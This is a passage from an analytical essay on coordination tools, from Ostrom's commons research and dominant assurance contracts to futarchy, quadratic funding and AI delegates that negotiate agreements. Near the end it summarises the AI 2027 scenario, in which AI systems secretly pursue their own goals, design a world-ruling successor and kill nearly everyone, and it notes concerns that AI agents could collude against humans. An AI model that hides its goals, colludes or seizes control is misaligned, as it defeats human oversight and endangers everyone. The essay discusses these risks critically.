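People who share a resource watch one another, and a first offender may face only a small fine or some embarrassment. Low first penalties make sense on a lake where fish farms' filters sometimes break down. Ostrom's team found no group that threatened to stop cooperating for good after a single violation, though theorists had often assumed that people keep agreements this way. Among a thousand fish farms, that threat would soon end cooperation.

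Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked the principles against 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found them well supported. Ostrom, describing an earlier version of the review, reported that about two-thirds of the studies fitted the principles. Researchers chose which places to study, so the sample is not random. Trust may also make it easier for people both to set up monitors and to look after a forest, in which case monitoring would explain less of the success.

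Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight people tokens to invest either privately or in a shared resource. A private token earned 5 cents. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared resource, it returned 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents in total, divided in proportion to what each person put in. The group does best at 36 tokens, where it earns $3.24 more than it would by investing everything privately. But if each person follows self-interest, they invest 8 tokens apiece, 64 in all, and the extra earnings fall to $1.28. People who couldn't talk earned even less. When the experimenters let people talk face to face, they usually agreed to invest less in the shared resource and mostly kept their word, even though nobody enforced the agreement.

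Hardin's prediction is mostly accurate for strangers who can't communicate, but not for people who can meet, make rules and watch each other. Ostrom's final principle is meant to extend this kind of cooperation to larger systems. But her successful groups all knew who their members were and relied on a government that at least left them alone, and countries in an arms race have neither advantage.

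### A contract that pays if it fails

Many useful things never get built because each person hopes that others will pay. An assurance contract deals with part of the problem. People pledge money towards a project but pay only if the pledges reach a target, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. But people who expect a project to miss its target gain nothing by pledging, so it may fail simply because everybody expects it to.

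In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which also pays people who pledged if the project fails. Suppose ten neighbours would each value a playground at $120, and an organiser asks each of them for $90. If all ten sign, she builds it. If anyone refuses, she returns the money and pays each signer $10 out of her own pocket. This is what one neighbour gains:

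| The other nine neighbours | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | $30 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $10 | $0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so a neighbour doesn't need to trust the others or guess what they will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which gives the contract its name. Without the $10 bonus, signing and not signing would tie in the second row. If all ten understand this, they all sign and the organiser never pays a bonus. If the playground costs $800, she keeps $100, which gives her a reason to organise the contract. She can lose at most $90 in bonuses.

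The result depends on needing every signature. If the organiser builds the playground once nine people have signed, the gains change:

| How many of the other nine sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | $30 | $120 |
| Eight | $30 | $0 |
| Seven or fewer | $10 | $0 |

A neighbour who expects the other nine to sign now does best by refusing and letting his children use the playground for free. The neighbours could agree that nine will sign and one won't, but each would prefer to be the one who doesn't. If they can't agree who that is and all reason alike, in equilibrium each signs with a probability of about 82 per cent, and the playground gets built only 44 per cent of the time.

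Requiring unanimity makes a large project likely to fail, because the organiser can't see what people really want. If each neighbour has a 95 per cent chance of valuing the playground at more than $90, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten do. With a hundred neighbours, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. For anything large, the organiser therefore has to accept some free riders and do without the guarantee.

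Even so, bonuses seem to help. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas ran laboratory experiments in which projects had to reach a funding target instead of getting everyone's signature. They reported in 2021 that refund bonuses could raise the share of successful campaigns by half or more. Paying the bonus only to early contributors worked as well as paying it to everybody, and cost less. They calculated that the bonuses could pay for themselves even after counting the failures. But the participants knew exactly how much each project was worth to them, and people rarely know that about a real project such as a playground.

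A contract of this kind could get a thousand fish farmers to buy filters, but to keep the filters running the following month, it would also have to name an inspector and set a penalty that a court would uphold.

### Betting on policies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means roughly that traders put the chance at 70 per cent. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price and passes on what they know. Betting is a possible answer to Yudkowsky's problem of the honest person who sounds like everyone else, because it gives people a reason not to bluff.

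In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and manage how officials calculate it afterwards. Speculators would bet on which policies they expect to raise it, and these markets would determine which policies the government adopts. Voters would keep control over the country's goals. Hanson argues that poor countries, many of them democracies, are poor largely because they more often adopt policies that hurt most people.

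Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre, and it has agreed to measure welfare in five years on a scale from 0 to 100. It opens two markets in contracts that will pay whatever the measure turns out to be. Trades in the first market stand only if the city adopts the charge, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. The city cancels the trades in whichever market doesn't apply and refunds the money. If the contract trades at 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, traders expect the charge to help, and the city adopts it.

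How well futarchy works depends on what the city measures. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), considers the properties of the measure potentially crucial, and notes that a country's total output is harder to manipulate than people's reports of their own finances. But even an accurate measure can leave out something people value. If it omits quiet streets, a policy that sacrifices them for a slightly higher score will win. Alexander makes the same complaint about competition in general, and futarchy avoids the problem only to the extent that people can write down what they value.

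Conditional prices can also reflect correlation rather than cause. Imagine a company that is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble. If it is healthy, its shares will be worth $100 if the board keeps the chief executive and $105 if it fires her. If it is in trouble, they will be worth $60 if the board keeps her and $65 if it fires her. Firing her therefore adds $5 in either case. But the board knows more than the traders do, and it will fire her 80 per cent of the time if the company is in trouble and only 20 per cent of the time if it is healthy.

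The shares are then worth $73 on average if the board fires her, because a firing usually means bad news, and $92 if it keeps her. A board that followed those prices would wrongly keep her. If a lottery decided instead, the shares would average $85 if she were fired and $80 if she stayed, so the prices would correctly favor firing her. One remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and cancel the bets on the rest. But the board must then sometimes do what it thinks is wrong, and traders must tie up money in bets that will usually be cancelled. Another remedy is for the board to promise to follow the prices. That helps if the board has no private information, but traders may still expect news before the market closes that will affect both the prices and the decision.

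Few organisations have tried futarchy. According to notes for an episode of the podcast Crazy Wisdom, Hanson names an early experiment in the 1980s at a company run by Jeffrey Wernick, and more recent ones in cryptocurrency and at an agency based in India. One of the cryptocurrency projects, MetaDAO, has used conditional markets since late 2023 to decide on proposals. It adopts a proposal if its token trades sufficiently higher in the market conditional on adoption than in the market conditional on rejection. The token's price is a convenient measure because its owners all want it to rise. A country has no equivalent measure, so success at MetaDAO would be weak evidence that futarchy could govern one.

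Markets that only provide information have a narrower use. Every farmer on the polluted lake already knows that filters would make them all richer, so a market that put the chance of this at 99 per cent would change nothing. A market could help the farmers choose between two kinds of filter.

### Matching small gifts

Quadratic funding is a way for a government or a rich sponsor to decide how much to add to other people's gifts. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2018 with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If donors give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *cₙ* dollars, the project receives

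(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)².

The sponsor pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave. A hundred gifts of $1 yield 100², or $10,000, so the sponsor adds $9,900. One gift of $100 yields 10², or $100, and the sponsor adds nothing. The formula favors projects that many people care about, because each person is most tempted to let others pay for those.

The squares and roots lead selfish donors to fund a project by the right amount. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the donations. If a donor has given *c* dollars, a small extra donation from him raises the project's total by *S*/√*c* times that donation. Let *v* be the value to this donor of one more dollar of spending on the project. A selfish donor gives until his last dollar brings him exactly a dollar's worth of benefit, which happens when *v* × *S*/√*c* = 1, or *v* = √*c*/*S*. The square roots sum to *S*, so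 adding up *v* for all the donors gives *S*/*S*, or 1. The last dollar spent on the project is therefore worth exactly a dollar to the donors as a group, which is the right place to stop.

This works only if every donor is a different person acting alone. Someone who splits a gift of *C* dollars equally among *n* fake accounts gets *n* × *C* dollars for his project. With a hundred accounts, $100 turns into $10,000. Real people can do the same thing by agreeing to give to one another's projects.

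Real sponsors also have limited money, and they usually shrink all the matching payments to fit. Fraud then takes money from honest projects. Suppose a sponsor has $10,000, and a hundred real people each give $1 to a library. A cheat gives $1 to himself from each of a hundred fake accounts. The formula would award the library and the cheat $9,900 each, so the sponsor shrinks both payments to $5,000. Without the cheat, the library would have received $9,900.

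Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has run the best-known rounds. Buterin reported that in one round in autumn 2019, 477 donors gave about $163,000 to more than 80 projects, and a sponsors' pool added $100,000. Four gifts of more than $10,000 each made up nearly half of the donations, though the formula adds little to a large gift when few other people give to the same project. As the matching pools grew, they attracted cheats, and Gitcoin has flagged thousands of suspicious accounts in a single round. It now asks donors for evidence that they are distinct people, and it reduces the match when the same accounts keep supporting the same projects, which also reduces the match for honest friends with similar interests. The rounds show that people will use the system, but they don't show that it picks better projects than a committee with the same budget would.

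### Who would adopt the tools

Defenders of Alexander can accept all this evidence and still point out that people have to coordinate to adopt a tool for coordinating. A post on the World Bank's website, *vote on values but bet on policies*, calls this a Catch-22. Somebody would have to try futarchy before governments could trust it, but the writer can hardly imagine any existing government adopting something so unproven. The post suggests trying it in new cities.

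*Inadequate Equilibria* includes a gloomier version of the argument. Under the American voting system, a vote for a third candidate is usually wasted, so people vote for whichever of the two main parties they dislike less. Voters could in theory demand a better system, but journalists don't regard voting reform as a serious subject, so leading candidates who want to look serious avoid it. Voters have also heard so many clever arguments from people with something to gain that they have no reason to trust an argument for voting reform.

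Reformers do sometimes succeed. When a reader of *Best Cause* asked for examples of a new institution that had worked in practice, another named Fargo, North Dakota. In 2018 its voters adopted approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, after a campaign organised by the Center for Election Science. This was the kind of small trial Hanson recommends. But in 2025 the state banned approval voting, and Fargo had to give it up. The ban shows that Ostrom's seventh principle, that governments must let people make their own rules, matters for elections too.

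All four tools also depend on outside enforcement, a weakness that small trials can't reveal. Farmers who share a canal can call the police if an outsider takes their water by force. The neighbours' contract needs a court, futarchy needs officials who obey the market, and quadratic funding needs a sponsor with money. Competing governments have no such authority above them. None of the four tools has ever stopped a worldwide race in which whoever holds back is eliminated.

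### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have nevertheless coordinated on a worldwide problem without a world ruler. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every country benefited from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it gave up CFCs, so each had a reason to let others bear the cost. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the gases. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and countries have now eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances it covers. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment from 2022, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

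Several parts of the treaty resemble the smaller tools. It would take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, much as a Kickstarter pledge binds nobody until enough people join. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. Members also agreed to restrict trade with nonmembers in the controlled substances and some products containing them.

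The treaty's trade restrictions turned a situation like the lake into one like the choice between websites. Suppose that joining costs a country $3 million more than it gains, and that losing trade in these goods with the whole world would cost it $5 million. If a share *x* of that trade is with members, staying out costs it 5*x* million dollars. Joining pays once *x* exceeds 60 per cent, so after enough countries have joined, the rest have a selfish reason to follow.

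The Montreal Protocol has survived at least one serious case of cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply. Catching the violation didn't take a global police force, because anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas in the air.

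The CFC treaty is a limited example because the United States, the largest producer, expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. Its government had estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, whereas a fish farmer who runs his filter alone spends $300 to save himself $1. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. A country that kept using the gases could make cheaper refrigerators, but it didn't gain any power over its neighbours. The treaty is good evidence against the claim that only a world ruler can solve a worldwide coordination problem, but much weaker evidence that governments could stop a race whose winner might dominate the rest.

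### A coordination takeoff

*Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a LessWrong post, answers the objection about adoption differently. It argues that coordination tools look weak because almost nobody has worked on them. The post claims that in the twentieth century hardly any economists, mathematicians or decision theorists spent even an hour a week on how humanity might solve its coordination problems. It counts prediction markets as one important discovery and speculates that some unknown number of others would be enough to make progress speed itself up, because each would help people find and adopt the next. AI researchers expect a similar process in an intelligence explosion.

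If each tool that people adopt leads them to adopt *r* more, adopting one eventually results in 1/(1 − *r*) tools in total, including the first. The total is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is greater than 1, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. The post doesn't estimate anything like *r*, and the cases described above don't suggest that it is high. Fargo's reform, for instance, spread to few other places before the state abolished it.

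The post also expresses modest confidence. It gives what it calls a culture of nihilism probably no more than a 90 per cent chance of keeping its grip on elites through the 2020s. It estimates that fewer than 500 people are ready to think about the problem at the necessary level, but presents this as encouraging because the number could grow quickly.

Readers disputed the post's history as well as its forecast. One pointed out that development economists, who know plenty about markets and incentives, have tried very hard to improve the world and found it difficult. Another wrote that after the Second World War, economists and game theorists, at least in the West, were proposing routes to peace and prosperity. If these readers are right, the field isn't as neglected as the post claims, and the easy discoveries may already have been made. A third reader wrote that prediction markets won't get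 anybody out of a bad Nash equilibrium.

Others worried about what would happen if it worked. Coordination is useful for any purpose, including spreading a religion by violence, and one commenter suspected that people's reluctance to join mass movements might be a public good. He later called this too extreme, since neighbours need to work together on projects such as building playgrounds. Another feared that "hypercoordination" could become a second Moloch. In *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a discussion of a similar idea, one participant expects people to resist because such systems seem to work better the more they invade privacy. Quadratic funding already has this problem, since the surest way to exclude fake donors is to identify every donor.

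One of the more sympathetic readers thought that coordination tends to improve over time, but slowly and unevenly. That reader would have had little fear for the future if slow progress were enough, but believed that one hard coordination problem, the risk from artificial general intelligence, might need to be solved sooner.

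## AI systems that negotiate and enforce agreements among many parties

With assurance contracts, prediction markets and the other tools that need no AI, people still have to find one another, agree on terms and catch cheats. Some economists, policy researchers and research funders think AI could do most of that work. Like Alexander, they expect powerful AI to transform coordination, but they want millions of machines that each represent a different person or organisation, rather than the single ruling machine he wants.

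Proponents hope AI will lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating an agreement and enforcing it. If AI made these costs very small, people might be able to settle many conflicts that now seem to need a regulator or a governing superintelligence.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase's 1960 paper "The Problem of Social Cost" is the source of the argument that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient result whichever of them holds the legal rights. A result is efficient if no other arrangement would leave them better off in total.

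Suppose a factory's waste does $500 of harm a month to a fish farm downstream, and a filter that costs $300 a month would prevent it. If the farmer has a right to clean water, the factory must either run the filter or buy his permission to pollute. He won't accept less than $500, so the factory runs the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the farmer can pay it to run the filter, and any price between $300 and $500 benefits them both. Here they settle on $400:

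| Who holds the right | What happens | Factory | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Factory runs the filter | −$300 | $0 | −$300 |
| Factory | Farmer pays $400 for the filter | +$100 | −$400 | −$300 |
| Factory | They make no deal | $0 | −$500 | −$500 |

As long as the factory and the farmer can make a deal, the filter runs whichever of them the law favors, and the law determines only who pays for it. If the filter cost $600, the water would stay dirty either way, because the factory could buy the farmer's permission to pollute for less than that.

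Now suppose negotiating costs $250 in legal fees. A deal saves only $200, so nobody makes one. If the factory holds the right, the farmer suffers $500 of harm that a $300 filter would have prevented. If the farmer holds the right, the factory installs the filter without any negotiation. When bargaining costs more than a deal would save, the law affects how much pollution there is as well as who pays.

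Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive. According to the legal scholar Pierre Schlag (2013), Coase credited another economist, George Stigler, with formulating the "Coase theorem". Coase thought his own aim had instead been to expose basic defects in how economists approached such problems.

The cost of reaching an agreement grows quickly when many people are involved. If the same pollution did $1 of harm to each of 500 households, they could each pay 60 cents to buy the filter and save $200 between them. But if it cost $2 to bring each household into the agreement, they would spend $1,000 to save $200. An AI system that did the job for 10 cents a household would cost $50, leaving the households $150 ahead.

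But even when bargaining is easy, a household can keep its 60 cents and let the other 499 pay. Tabarrok designed his contract to solve this free-rider problem.

### Krier's delegates

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. It describes a society that settles many of its conflicts through AI systems that negotiate and enforce agreements.

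Everybody would have a delegate, an AI system that represents only that person and learns their preferences from conversations and from their choices. It might learn, for example, that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. Krier doesn't expect one giant AI to do all this, because running the most general model for every small task would be too expensive.

The delegates would settle conflicts by setting prices. A parent whose child has asthma might want diesel trucks to avoid her street, so her delegate would charge them a "clean air fee". A truck's delegate would pay the fee or choose another route, whichever was cheaper. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, everyone's delegates could drop their prices to zero or pay other drivers to clear the road. A few cents is too little to go to court over, so the delegates would rely on reputations and escrow, in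 which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised.

Delegates could also negotiate as a group. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the delegates of 10,000 residents could agree on a single price almost instantly. Krier would keep some questions out of the market, such as the character of a neighbourhood, where people could have equal votes regardless of wealth. He expects people to start with small matters like the office thermostat and to trust delegates with larger ones as the delegates prove reliable.

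The state would still decide who starts with which rights, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. It would also run the courts that enforce contracts and forbid delegates from helping with crimes. Krier calls this role "framework guarantor". He concedes that nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, so the state has to prevent such acts by force.

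Krier also admits that a government can break its promises to its own citizens, because no higher authority can enforce them. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make abuses harder to hide. That would help voters and judges who already have some power over the government, but they would still have to punish the abuses themselves.

Krier proposes a remedy for local coordination traps within a functioning state. He hopes the method might one day help with disputes between states, but he doesn't explain who would fill the role of the courts.

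### Markets, mediators and cryptography

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They set superintelligence aside and ask what happens when shoppers, job seekers and firms use AI agents, programs that can search, negotiate and buy things for them. They expect people to adopt agents first in markets where many already pay a human to act for them, such as housing.

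Agents could also make better kinds of market practical. One is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. This continues until every job seeker has been kept or has no employers left to try. No worker and employer would then both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is impractical for a person facing thousands of jobs but might be easy for an agent that knows her tastes.

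But making transactions easier can also make a market worse. If a hundred people each apply to five of a hundred jobs, employers receive five applications on average, and each one is a sign of interest. If agents let everybody apply for everything, every employer receives a hundred applications and can't tell from them who wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to take effort. They also warn that firms may make their prices harder to compare, and they leave open whether people will be better off overall.

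The research group Forethought is more interested in politics and diplomacy. It has sketched six tools, including AI mediators that interview everyone in a group and propose a decision, and AI arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply. Another is an AI inspector that would examine one side's confidential data, answer questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. Two companies or countries could then verify a promise without revealing everything else. Forethought considers the inspector one of the hardest of the six to build, because the side being inspected might give it false evidence.

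In 2024 a Google DeepMind team reported on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement that its members might all accept. The British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging for AI-mediated discussion, but the participants had nothing to gain by lying and didn't have to keep to what they had agreed.

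ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a research programme on keeping agreements. ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, has set aside nearly £50 million for it. The agency wants AI agents to make contracts with one another directly, using cryptography and secure hardware instead of a trusted intermediary. For example, you could show a lender your financial history and receive proof that the lender had deleted it after deciding on your loan. ARIA thinks this work can begin even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned", since good security doesn't depend on the other side being trustworthy.

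ARIA plans to find out what works by holding competitions in which agents must complete a task without breaking their owner's security rules, even as hostile agents try to make them do so. One venue will be a physical site in Britain where agents run organisations that trade in a small economy.

### Barter among AI agents

The economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan tested whether AI agents could coordinate without an institution. Each agent started with one good and had a different one as its target. It could take one action per round, such as proposing a swap, and succeeded if it ended up with its target good.

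Barter worked with only a few agents, but with eight to twelve, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. Two agents can swap directly only if they want each other's goods, which becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of eight agents wants a good chosen at random from the other seven, the chance that the owner of the good you want also wants yours is one in seven. With twelve agents, it is one in eleven. Agents without a direct match have to arrange a chain of trades.

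Imas and Krishnan then tried three other arrangements. A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either, and the IOUs never became money, even though the agents could explain that money would be sensible. Finally, they set up an exchange with money where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent got what it wanted, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

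The planner's failure is weak evidence for Hayek's view of planning. A short conventional program, given what each agent had and wanted, could have solved such a small problem immediately. The difficulty therefore lay with the language models, and better ones may need less help.

The exchange is better evidence for the middle position, since it coordinated the agents without deciding who should get what. But people had to build it, and Imas and Krishnan assumed that it would run without faults. The experiment gives little support to the view that delegates will create their own institutions.

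### Holdouts and secrets

Even when talking is free, delegates may have reasons to hold out or lie. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners and would pay up to $300,000 in total. The homeowners would accept as little as $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 respectively, so there is plenty of room for a deal. But each can block it, so each is tempted to demand most of the $300,000.

Krier suggests a bargaining club in which the owners privately tell a program the least they would accept, and the program makes the developer a single offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating is pointless because it can make the deal fail and doesn't increase anyone's payment, but it can increase the payment of the owner whose figure sets the price. If all three owners are honest, the price is $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. If the third owner claims $90,000, the total rises to $270,000,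 the developer still accepts, and she gets an extra $30,000. She risks losing the deal because she doesn't know how much the developer would pay, but honesty may still not be her best choice.

A common price can also prevent a good deal. If the third owner really needed $110,000, the program would set the total price at $330,000 and the developer would refuse, even though the owners would have accepted a total of $140,000.

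Krier also proposes that an owner pay a regular fee in proportion to the price she claims. At 1 per cent, a demand for $10 million would cost her $100,000 a year. A group that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people who would have benefited from it, such as future tenants. These rules would discourage bluffing, but a pensioner who demanded a high price because she was truly attached to her home would have to pay too.

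Two people can fail to agree for the same reason. Suppose the fish farmer doesn't know whether the factory's filter costs $300 or $450, and thinks the two are equally likely. If he offers $450, the factory accepts and he gains $50. If he offers $300, he has an even chance of gaining $200, or $100 on average. So he offers $300, and half the time the factory refuses and the pollution continues, even though the filter would have been worth its cost.

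In this case a mediator could propose $475, which both sides would accept. But the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if neither side can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy, however clever the negotiators are. Forethought acknowledges such results and aims only for mediators that make lying rarely worthwhile.

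An inspector that can keep secrets would do more, because it could check the factory's accounts to confirm what the filter costs, though it couldn't confirm in the same way how much somebody values a quiet street.

### Unequal delegates and people with little money

Some readers of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, worried that richer people would have better AI delegates. One pointed out that AI systems might differ in intelligence much more than people do, and that a powerful agent could cheat both the payment system and any regulators who pursued it.

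Krier replies that delegates will become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He would also give people vouchers for delegates, much as some countries provide public defenders. The comparison with phones is weak because delegates, unlike phones, would compete against each other. Lawyers are a closer comparison, and people pay a great deal for a slightly better one. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefits of a better agent to level off eventually, but note that if agents perform better with more computing power, people may spend more on them when more is at stake.

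There is some evidence that the differences already matter. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle as buyers and sellers. They found that some models got much better deals than others, and that some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms.

Even if everyone had an equally good AI delegate, bargaining would still favor people with more money. Suppose a factory has the right to pollute, and its pollution does $500 of harm to a woman who has only $100. A filter would cost $300, so she couldn't pay for it even with the best delegate and no bargaining costs. Economists would still call the result efficient, because they measure harm by what people are willing and able to pay. Trucks routed to minimize clean air fees would likewise tend to drive through poor neighborhoods, where people would accept less money for the same fumes.

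Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell his right to clean water cheaply because he needs the cash, and he calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. If the woman had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay her or install the filter. He would start from the rights people already have under the law and let democratic governments change them. This is reasonable, but people must then solve the hardest part through politics before the bargaining begins. It also assumes that people keep enough political power to defend their rights even if machines make their labour worth much less.

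Other readers objected to the idea itself. One wrote that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. Another thought Krier had paid too little attention to everything between the state and the individual. This reader expected businesses would often have no reason to bargain with customers separately, and wanted fairly large intermediary institutions to bargain for them.

### Collusion and control of the platform

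Tools that help neighbours cooperate would also help cartels. Forethought fears that companies could use confidential tools to fix prices and that small groups could use them to plan coups. ARIA lists the danger that AI agents that know cryptography could collude against humans.

Forethought replies that somebody will build these tools anyway, and that the public could use them to organise against abuses. In one respect, the public has more to gain from easier bargaining than companies do, because five companies can already meet to negotiate, while a million customers have no practical way to do so.

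But cartels would gain enforceable agreements, which customers already have. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so each member of a cartel can profit by secretly undercutting the rest, like a farmer who leaves the Filter Pact. A contract that enforced itself without a court would remove that weakness. This adds a risk to ARIA's plan to do without intermediaries, because an intermediary can refuse to help a cartel. Forethought prefers to begin with tools that are harder to misuse, such as mediation that everybody can inspect.

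Customers also have to worry about who runs the platform where the agents meet. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that you bring yourself from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends you while you use it. The platform's agent may work better because it has access to more data, but it may also steer you towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms can also block outside agents.

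In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, the economist David Rothschild expects people to end up with their own agents, but he warns that dominant platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can talk to one another. The platforms would then keep most of the gains. He thinks an open network will need good protection against fraud, because people tolerate closed platforms partly for the safety they provide.

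Krier relies on competition, because people can leave an agent that serves them badly, and ARIA hopes that shared security standards will let agents deal with one another directly. Both ideas would help. But the barter experiment succeeded fully only when every trade went through one exchange, and an exchange becomes more useful as more people join it. If customers can't easily leave, the exchange's owner can set the rules for everyone.

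### When an enforcer becomes a ruler

Since countries have no court above them, they could try building an AI system to enforce their treaties.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes how this could go wrong. In the worse of its two endings, the United States and China come to depend on superintelligent AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. Both countries build huge arsenals, and in 2029 the two systems negotiate what looks like a peace agreement. The countries replace the two systems with a joint successor called Consensus-1, which runs on new chips that can run nothing else. People believe it will serve all humanity, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two systems that designed it. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

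The two AI systems avoid a war and get much of what they want, so in that sense they solve their coordination problem. But the story illustrates that an enforcer can follow an agreement perfectly and still be a disaster for anyone who wasn't really a party to it, though it doesn't show how likely such an outcome is.

Consensus-1 is also a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since it controls the world's affairs and nobody can threaten its position. A description on the LessWrong page *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* calls it an "Earth-ruling superintelligence". In this version, it limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent, and it has robotic police to enforce the limits.

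A weaker enforcer can uphold an agreement without ruling the parties. Suppose two countries each have a strength of 1 and the enforcer has a strength of *e*. If one country cheats, the other country and the enforcer have a combined strength of 1 + *e* against 1, so even a small *e* makes their side stronger. If both countries want to remove the enforcer, they have a combined strength of 2 against *e*, so they can do so as long as *e* is less than 2. Above that, they can no longer threaten its position, and it becomes a singleton once it also controls enough of what they do.

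Even within the safe range, the countries can remove the enforcer only if they agree to, and it can survive by favouring one of them. It can also grow stronger after they sign the treaty, especially if it runs their factories or designs their weapons. In *AI 2027*, both countries give up every chip that could run a rival system, which leaves them little means of resisting.

The countries could instead build an inspector that only reports violations, as atmospheric scientists did when CFC emissions rose, and carry out any punishment themselves. This is enough only if they can respond before a cheat gains a decisive advantage. If inspectors need two months to discover a violation and other countries need three more to respond, the treaty can work when the cheat would need a year to gain that advantage, but not when it would need only four months. In that case, the countries would have to give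 an enforcer the power to stop a violation at once, such as control over the chips, and they would need a way to take that power back.

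## Whether greater intelligence removes coordination failures

The hope that AI can negotiate and police agreements is part of a broader claim that people fail to coordinate mainly because they aren't clever enough. The AI researcher Stephen Casper encountered this claim after he published *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), a post in which he urged people who work on AI safety to put less effort into alignment and more into institutions.

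Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying cities. He blames the remaining danger, war, on institutions rather than engineering. He expects powerful AI to spread to many developers, as earlier inventions did, and expects some of those developers to be malicious or reckless. He also thinks existing alignment methods are probably good enough. He would rather build up governments' expertise, make developers more accountable and prepare for disasters, and he expects this work never to end.

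A commenter replied that this made little sense, because if people build AI far more capable than themselves and manage to align or control it, they won't face the same coordination problems as today. The commenter thought the struggle would last a few decades at most, until humanity handed over to a more intelligent successor.

Casper suspected that he and the commenter disagreed about whether a small regime would take over the world. He thought this unlikely, and warned that people could use such a view to justify harmful acts. The commenter replied that they had only meant "most coordination problems being things you can solve by being smarter", probably by more honest means than people have used in the past. The commenter expected institutions to change, as they did with democracy and the internet, but thought the important thing was whether they make good decisions. Casper apologised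 for the misunderstanding and didn't go on to dispute the claim about being smarter.

In the fish farm example, a more intelligent farmer would still gain $299 a month by switching off his filter. But an inventor might design a filter that costs less than $1 a month. Every farmer would then run one without any agreement, because his own waste costs him $1 a month. Invention helps less when rivals want to dominate each other, because they will also race for each new device. To solve the problem in those cases, greater intelligence has to produce agreements that nobody can break.

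### Reading code and merging goals

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because neither company knows everything about the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the company's benefit instead of their own. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because two of them could create a third that pursued a combination of their goals.

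A participant in a later discussion described how this might work. The two systems would agree on a design, build the new system where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. They could arrange the steps so that any attempt to cheat would help the other side.

Two evenly matched systems could both gain a great deal by merging instead of fighting. If they fight over resources worth 100 and the war destroys 40, each can expect to end up with 30. A merged system that spends at least 30 on each system's original goals is no worse for either than war, and an even split gives each 50.

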